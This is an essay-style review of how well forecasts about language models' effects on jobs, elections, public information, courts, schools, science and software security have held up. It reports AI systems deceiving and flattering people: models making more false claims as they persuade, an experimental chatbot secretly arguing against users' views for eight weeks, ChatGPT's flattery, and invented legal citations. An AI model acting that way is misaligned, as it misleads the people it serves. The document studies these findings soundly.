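Many people use chatbots at work without any support from their employers. In Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own, 41% of workers in the exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work, though only 7% did so daily. Where employers provided all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

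Use varies widely between industries. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada had used generative AI at work in the year before March 2026. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services but 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. This roughly fits the exposure scores, which were much higher for office work than for physical work.

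More firms use generative AI than have benefited from it. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

These figures fit Acemoglu's view that many tasks a model could do are not yet worth handing over to it, but they can't confirm his estimate of 0.66%. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT, and the gain he estimates would add less than 0.07 points a year, which ordinary changes in the economy would hide.

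### How well do the forecasts fit so far?

Eloundou and colleagues' scores helped identify the affected occupations. In the American payroll data, young people did worse in the two most exposed groups and better in the other three. But trainees and managers with 20 years' experience in the same occupation had the same score, though only the trainees did worse. The scores also didn't distinguish between tasks people hand over to a model and tasks it helps them do.

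Amodei was right to focus on entry-level jobs, but the change so far is much smaller than he forecast. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% in 43 months. At that rate, it would be about 22% below its starting level by mid-2030, less than half the loss Amodei thought possible. The comparison is rough because exposed jobs and entry-level white-collar jobs are not quite the same, and better models could speed up the decline. Mass unemployment has not appeared, and Todd found that most forecasters had expected no large effect on employment by now.

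None of the three forecasts specified that firms would hire fewer young people while keeping the staff they had, or that pay would hardly change. This matters because governments often prepare for automation by planning help for people who lose their jobs. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in the layoff figures and may not qualify for that help.

Whether this counts as disruption depends on whose preparations you consider. Someone who started a computing degree in 2021 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated into a much weaker market for junior staff. An experienced worker in the same field may have noticed little except a new tool and some extra checking.

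## Has public information been disrupted, and in the way that was forecast?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first released only a version with 124 million. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released those versions in stages, ending with the full model nine months after the announcement.

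*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored online forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no clear case of it. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the researchers thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. OpenAI couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, so the lack of clear cases on the forums is weak evidence about those groups.

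Holding the model back had a limited effect, because students at Brown University built and published a similar one, partly to show that it was possible. In 2022, Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the model's parameters leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Solaiman and colleagues made one good forecast. They expected somebody to build an easy-to-use public tool for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse language models, but they couldn't say when. OpenAI released such a tool, ChatGPT, three years later.

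### What cheap text was supposed to change

The most detailed forecast came from Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint project of OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown that drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway public opinion. They expected language models to change three things:

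- **Who runs the campaigns.** Cheaper propaganda would attract more groups, and firms that sell it for hire would become more important.
- **How they work.** Campaigns would grow, and new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time.
- **What they publish.** Foreign propagandists would write more convincingly for cultures they don't know well. They would also be harder to catch, because investigators often find a campaign by spotting the same text in many places, and a model can word every post differently.

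Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but not about exactly how they would use them. They gave no date or size for any of the changes they listed. They also left open when easy-to-use tools would reach the public, which had already happened with ChatGPT's release two months before they published.

### The argument that the fears were overblown

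Later that year, in *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied to such warnings by arguing that a shortage of false stories had never limited misinformation. Anyone who wants such stories can already find more than they could read. In rich democracies, the average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. They tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. If a machine wrote a million more false articles, this group would have no more time to read them, and everyone else still wouldn't be looking for them.

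They made a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has let people fake convincing pictures for decades, and AI can improve honest journalism too. Because reliable news is much more common than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misleading content. They also pointed out that the main expense of tailoring messages to each reader is reaching people, which language models do not reduce.

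The argument is strongest for articles and posts, which have to compete for attention, and weaker for conversations. Simon and colleagues mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but called the idea entirely speculative and did not pursue it. They also set aside the mistakes chatbots make when people use them in good faith, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread.

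### The elections of 2024

The year 2024 was a good test because more than 2 billion people in at least 50 countries were due to vote. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral AI-made falsehoods in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the American presidential campaign had far more, though the institute still called the amount "relatively moderate".

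The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that it had found no conclusive evidence that such material meaningfully affected any result that year. Its reasons were that there was little of it compared with ordinary falsehoods from politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Both fit what Simon and colleagues had argued.

A lack of conclusive evidence doesn't rule out small effects. Nobody could detect a shift of a tenth of a percentage point in a national vote and trace it to a few fake videos. Counts of viral cases also miss private messages and fakes that nobody recognised. But those who predicted a catastrophe expected effects that would be much easier to see.

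### Campaigns and covert operations since then

American campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the November midterms, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Chris Walker, 2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

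The rise is enormous, but it differs somewhat from what Goldstein and colleagues forecast. Most of the advertisements were videos, and well-funded campaigns ran many of them openly. Spending averaged about $620,000 per advertisement. An AI video costs little to make, so most of that money presumably paid for showing it to people, which Simon and colleagues said was the main expense. The totals also don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

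Covert operations have followed the forecast more closely. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a firm using Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients with different political aims. Goldstein and colleagues had expected this kind of propaganda for hire, although none of the firm's posts went viral. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. The operation tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of its work (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

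The Iranian case supports the forecast that foreign propagandists would write more convincingly. It counts slightly against the forecast that they would be harder to catch, because a propagandist who uses a company's chatbot leaves a record with that company. Operations that run a downloaded model on their own computers leave no such record, so developers' reports are probably too reassuring.

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reports that experts also worry people will stop believing real footage. Simon and colleagues had already argued that politicians were dismissing genuine recordings as fakes long before generative AI, and that whether this works depends more on partisanship and trust than on technology. Chatbots are little help to voters who want to check whether footage is real. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute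 at New York University, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

### How persuasive is a chatbot?

The largest experiments on this question tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had tens of thousands of British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate their agreement again. They measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

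The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 shifted them by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more than that.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
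| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Persuasiveness rose gradually with compute, like the smooth trends Ganguli and colleagues found, but later training could matter more than size. The small gain from personal information supports Simon and colleagues' doubt that tailored messages would make much difference.

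The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. When they used these predictions to choose its replies, a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a leading company's best model or its permission.

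The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims also gets a larger share of them wrong.

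Models can now also persuade people better than skilled debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so the advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can deliver. Much of the debaters' disadvantage may therefore be specific to typed conversation.

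### Why a laboratory effect may not reach the polls

In an experiment around the 2024 American election, reported by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is a large effect compared with that of political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But it doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of these voters changed their vote, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale will probably still vote for Trump.

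The change in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation that long before an election, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.02 points.

A change of opinion does not reliably predict action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, these requests raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who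 already agreed with the petition. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to act than to convert opponents.

The biggest difference from ordinary life is that the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. They built the chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued in this way against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the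 end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change in the vote is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention.

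Rarity doesn't fully explain the smaller effect. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, so a few sentences in a chat about something else were much less persuasive than a debate. People in the hidden-persuasion group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which is a commercial drawback.

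Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's instructions mild and didn't train the model to persuade, so a determined company could probably build a more persuasive one. But opinions about basic income should have been easier to shift than opinions about a presidential candidate, because few people have firm views on the policy. I find this study better evidence about elections than the paid conversations, because it measures how often persuasion reaches people as well as how well it works.

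Sceptics were therefore right that reaching people is the main obstacle, but they underestimated what a chatbot can do once someone is talking to it. How much that matters depends on how often people bring up politics with chatbots. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. These shares could rise. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary.

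Political groups are trying to influence what language models say. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a service that tracks what the models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a conservative group has studied which sources the models cite. These efforts differ from the uses that Goldstein and colleagues listed, which involved using models to persuade people.

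### Machine-written pages and lost visitors

Early warnings about propaganda paid less attention to the ordinary web. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) cited estimates that AI could soon produce 99% or more of all information on the internet. The marketing firm Graphite later ran a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector. It estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by late 2024, and that the share then levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, and a sample of articles leaves out most of what is online, but the estimated share is far below 99%.

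GPT-3 could already write passable articles in 2020, so the flood of AI-written articles came mostly from cheap mass use of an old ability. Graphite found that people still wrote most of the articles that ranked well in Google's search results, so the supply of AI-written articles is a poor measure of their influence.

Publishers face a different problem, because a reader who gets an answer from a machine may never visit the page it came from. Google began showing AI summaries above its search results to all American users in May 2024. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% without one. This may be partly because Google shows summaries for simple questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Models had been able to summarise text for years, but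 the change came when the dominant search engine put summaries at the top of the page.

Question-and-answer sites lost contributors as well as readers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. In this case a new ability did matter, because people stopped asking each other the kinds of questions the model could now answer well. The decline also creates a problem for later models, because developers train them on public answers and fewer people are now writing those answers.

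Goldstein and colleagues did not list any of these losses among the changes they expected. The risk lists of 2021 came closer because they included a warning that AI could reduce work for artists, but that is very different from a prediction that search engines would keep readers away from newspapers.

### Wrong answers about the news

False answers, by contrast, were on those lists from the start. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. It found serious sourcing problems in 31%, such as missing sources or sources that didn't support the claim, and major accuracy problems in 20%, such as invented details or outdated facts.

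Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and have high standards for sourcing, so the 45% figure overstates how many answers would have misled a reader. The 20% figure is a closer estimate, though still high for a news service. The models have changed since 2025. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about elections, a better result than many people had feared.

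Language models have always made things up, but many more people now use them. Simon and colleagues had seen no clear way for such errors to spread, yet a fault in one model can reach everyone who uses it, as with ChatGPT's flattery.

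## How have courts, schools, science and software security been affected?

Courts, universities, journals and software projects receive more written work than anyone can check thoroughly. They used to rely partly on the effort needed to produce it as a sign that it was sound. A lawyer who cited six cases had probably looked them up, a student who handed in a good essay had probably learned something, and a stranger who sent in a detailed report of a software flaw had probably found one. With language models, people can produce this kind of text with almost no effort, but checking it takes about as long as before.

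Two law professors at Boston University think the damage will be fatal. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By an institution they mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or education, as opposed to a particular court or university. They expect AI to damage these norms in three ways:

- People hand over work that needs skill, lose the skill, and then have to repair the machine's mistakes.
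- Automated decisions remove the moments when somebody might have stopped to think or objected.
- People who consult a machine instead of each other have fewer chances to argue, build trust and form a common purpose.

Hartzog and Silbey worry less about misuse than about the damage they think AI does when it works as designed. In one of their examples, the tax authority demands $100,000 because an AI system found unpaid taxes. No official can explain how the system found them, so the taxpayer gets no reason to accept the sum, even if it is right.

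Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that they never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman complains that they seem to compare AI with ideal institutions rather than real ones. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between a chatbot and no help. Perlman thinks the effects will depend on the institution and on how people use AI.

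Paul Horwitz (2026), who reviewed both papers for the law site Jotwell, describes Perlman's approach as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as seeing a threat so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. He also suspects that AI is speeding up a decline in institutions that began long before it. Hartzog and Silbey argue mostly from theory and examples, so their claim needs checking against what has happened in particular fields.

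### Courts: cases that never existed

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Judges could usually assume that those decisions existed, because inventing a convincing one took more work than finding a real one. A language model can write a realistic citation whether or not the case exists.

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers from doing the same. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

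Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of such cases. The totals below come from three sources that quoted the list at different times: Jones (2025) in *AI Hallucination Cases*, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

| Date | Cases on the list | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
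| 16 July 2025 | 212 | |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total doubled about every four months in the first period, but would take more than eight months to double at the pace of the second. Growth is slowing in percentage terms, although Charlotin is adding more cases each day than before. Some of this increase may reflect better searching, since a case can join the list long after the court decided it. About two-thirds of the cases are American.

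Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list can't include fake citations that nobody noticed, so the real number is higher. Still, the 2,184 listed cases are a tiny share of the millions that courts handle each year.

Some American judges responded by making lawyers certify that they had checked any text written by AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, pointing out that lawyers were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

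This partly supports Perlman. Anyone can look up a citation, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so, and the old rules already allow punishment. But punishment hasn't stopped lawyers from citing cases that don't exist, and judges and opponents now spend time searching for them. DeepMind's 2021 list of risks included bad legal advice, so the error was foreseeable, but it was harder to foresee that lawyers would keep making it after years of embarrassing headlines.

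Hartzog and Silbey most fear that judges will hand decisions about bail and sentencing to software. Invented citations are a poor test of that fear, because a judge who follows an algorithm's bad recommendation may leave no false citation to find.

### Schools: good essays from students who learned less

Teachers can't observe learning directly, so they set an essay and treat a good one as evidence that the student understands the subject. That inference is now much weaker. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveys about a thousand undergraduates each year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that the share using generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the share at 94%.

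In the 2025 survey, the most common uses were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas. Many teachers would allow all three, so the share of students who use AI does not measure how many cheat.

Many universities first hoped that software could detect AI writing. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool six months later. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of these essays as AI-written but made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Most of the detectors looked for low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily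 predict the words in a text. People with a smaller English vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences.

Newer detectors may be more accurate, but even a small error rate causes trouble when a university checks many essays. If its students hand in 200,000 honest essays a year, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would lead to 2,000 false accusations. Now that nearly every student uses AI for something, even a correct detection is weak evidence that a student broke a rule.

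Universities have started to change how they assess students. According to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*, 65% of students in the latest survey, from December 2025, said assessment had changed significantly because of AI. The Decoder reports that most students consider AI skills essential, but fewer than half feel their lecturers support them.

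New forms of assessment can protect grades, but they don't show whether students who use chatbots learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving the answer, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI. The table compares each chatbot group with the students who had only books and notes.

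| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% better | About the same |

The first row is what Hartzog and Silbey would predict, since students who handed over the thinking learned less. The second row fits Perlman's view better, because the same underlying model didn't reduce learning when it gave help differently. But it didn't raise exam results either, so even the better chatbot mostly made students look more capable than they were. The study covered one subject at one school, and a longer course could produce different results.

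Students may not notice the problem. The Decoder mentions a case study of medical students in which those who relied only on AI, with no human feedback, did worst but felt most confident.

Of the four fields, schools provide the best evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's argument. A judge needs a correct filing and doesn't much care how the lawyer produced it, whereas a teacher needs an essay only as a sign that the student has learned to write one.

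### Science: more results than people can check

Scientific papers, and the expert reviews that journals request for them, now contain a lot of machine-written text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched over 15 million abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release, such as "delves". They estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. The share reached 40% in some groups of papers.

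Much of this is probably harmless, since many researchers use a model to correct their English. Machine-written reviews are more worrying, because journals and conferences ask for reviews to get an expert's judgement. Weixin Liang, Zachary Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Models have become much better since then, so the share is probably higher now.

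In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Human mathematicians would have needed years to write that much, and journals have far too few reviewers to read it quickly.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of the manuscripts, but it counts only errors found within a day.

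About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A program such as Lean checks every step of such a proof, so readers only have to confirm that it proves the statement they care about. The other papers, nearly 400 of them, had no such code. If a specialist needed a week to read each one, reading them all would take one person about eight years.

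Few other sciences have anything like Lean. A computer can't confirm that a drug works, so ideas for new drugs still have to go through laboratory tests and trials. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

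The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Google sells AI, but a growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't obviously help it do so. The backlog isn't necessarily harmful, because it could mean that scientists have more good ideas than before. But they have to choose which ideas to test first, and a well-written proposal is no longer much evidence that someone has thought hard about it.

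The evidence from science therefore partly supports each side. Mathematicians already had a way of checking proofs that works regardless of who or what wrote them, and it now covers almost half of a large batch of results. Peer review has no equivalent check, and a reviewer who lets a model write the review fails to provide the expertise the journal asked for.

### Software security: flaws found faster than people can fix them

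Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to be rare and require expertise. Maintainers got few good reports, and whoever found a flaw usually kept it secret for 90 days so that maintainers could fix it before attackers learned of it.

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says progress is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and repair what the models find.

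Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November they were:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

(The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review.)

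The models were right about 94% of the flaws that the firms reviewed, but only about 12% of the reports had led to a repair. In May, Anthropic had attributed the small number of repairs partly to the 90-day period, which had barely begun. Nearly six months later, there were still few repairs compared with reports, although many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

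Maintainers also have to handle large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports and review more code. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many of these projects lack reliable funding. Companies that repair their own code have moved faster, using another Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Much of the delay therefore comes from a shortage of people, which more funding could partly solve.

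In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious, criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But the evidence for a wider increase in disclosed flaws doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws.

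Researchers' forecast for software flaws was also much too low. In June, they expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). With seven weeks of the year left, the actual number was already about 50% higher.

So far, flaws found by AI don't seem especially dangerous. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws from the first half of the year, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck's figure for all flaws has stayed at about 1.4%. But if the number of flaws doubles and this share stays the same, defenders will have twice as many attacks to prepare for. At 1.4%, the 2025 total implies about 670 exploited flaws, and a total of 100,000 would imply 1,400.

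Security teams have adapted, though this has taken some effort. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly update.

Experts disagree about whether the worst is over. In early November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in repairs had peaked. Days later, Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" within months that would leave too little time to repair critical infrastructure.

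Hartzog and Silbey are right that AI can cause trouble by working as intended, as this case shows. But AI has mostly overloaded the people who repair software, without making them less skilled or less willing to cooperate. If they catch up, the software will be safer than before, so this case fits Perlman's view better.

### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can also break things. After a series of failures in November 2026, many people wondered whether this was already happening. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported on the failures for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

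| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and other office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped flights across the United States for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
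| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage.

The NSA outage is the only one in the table that an official linked to flaws found by AI. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems failed to restart afterwards, including the NSA's. His account is compatible with the agency's, since installing fixes is a normal part of maintenance.

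Hendrix and Faler took all these incidents as a sign that the rush to repair software was breaking it. That explanation is plausible for the NSA but unproven for the rest. A network fix did go wrong at Microsoft, but the company didn't say what the fix was for, so the outage isn't evidence that AI was involved.

The risk may still grow, because so many organisations use the same software. On 17 November, the day of the NSA outage, American authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. A start-up had used AI to help find the flaw. After each such discovery, thousands of organisations must choose between installing an update quickly, with less testing, and leaving a known flaw open to attackers.

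## If progress follows a trend, can its social effects be foreseen?

The hope that people can foresee what language models will do to society rests on a chain of reasoning that few people write out in full:

1. A model's loss follows a scaling law.
2. Its abilities follow from its loss.
3. What people do with an ability follows from the ability.
4. So anyone who knows the scaling law and the planned compute can foresee the social effects.

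Compute predicts loss well, but loss predicts ability less well, because many tasks follow no clear trend and later training adds abilities that the loss doesn't reflect. Errors build up along the chain even if a defender of the argument accepts this weakness and asks only for rough forecasts. If each of the first three steps has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is only about half.

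Predicting how models will be used from what they can do is hard for a different reason, because the missing facts aren't in any model or test. A forecast of low ability can still rule out some effects, since no firm will replace its programmers with models that can't write working programs. But a forecast of high ability shows only that such effects are possible.

### What a firm needs to know besides ability

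Suppose a firm is deciding whether to try a model on a task before giving it to an employee. The employee's time costs h dollars, each attempt by the model costs c, and checking the result costs k. If the checker catches every failure and the employee then does the work, the expected cost of trying the model first is

c + k + (1 − p) × h

where p is the model's chance of success. This is less than h when

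p > (c + k) / h

With invented costs of $60 for the employee and $2 for the model, the success rate that makes the model worth trying depends heavily on checking:

| Cost of checking | Success rate above which the model saves money |
|---|---|
| $5 | 12% |
| $20 | 37% |
| $50 | 87% |
| $58 or more | Never |

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the success rate will double from 30% to 60%. A firm that can check the work for $5 was already using the model, and a firm that pays $50 still won't use it. Only the firm whose checking cost falls between these changes what it does. A scaling law can at best predict p. The other numbers depend on wages, prices and the kind of work, and a new rule requiring a qualified professional to sign off every result could immediately raise k.

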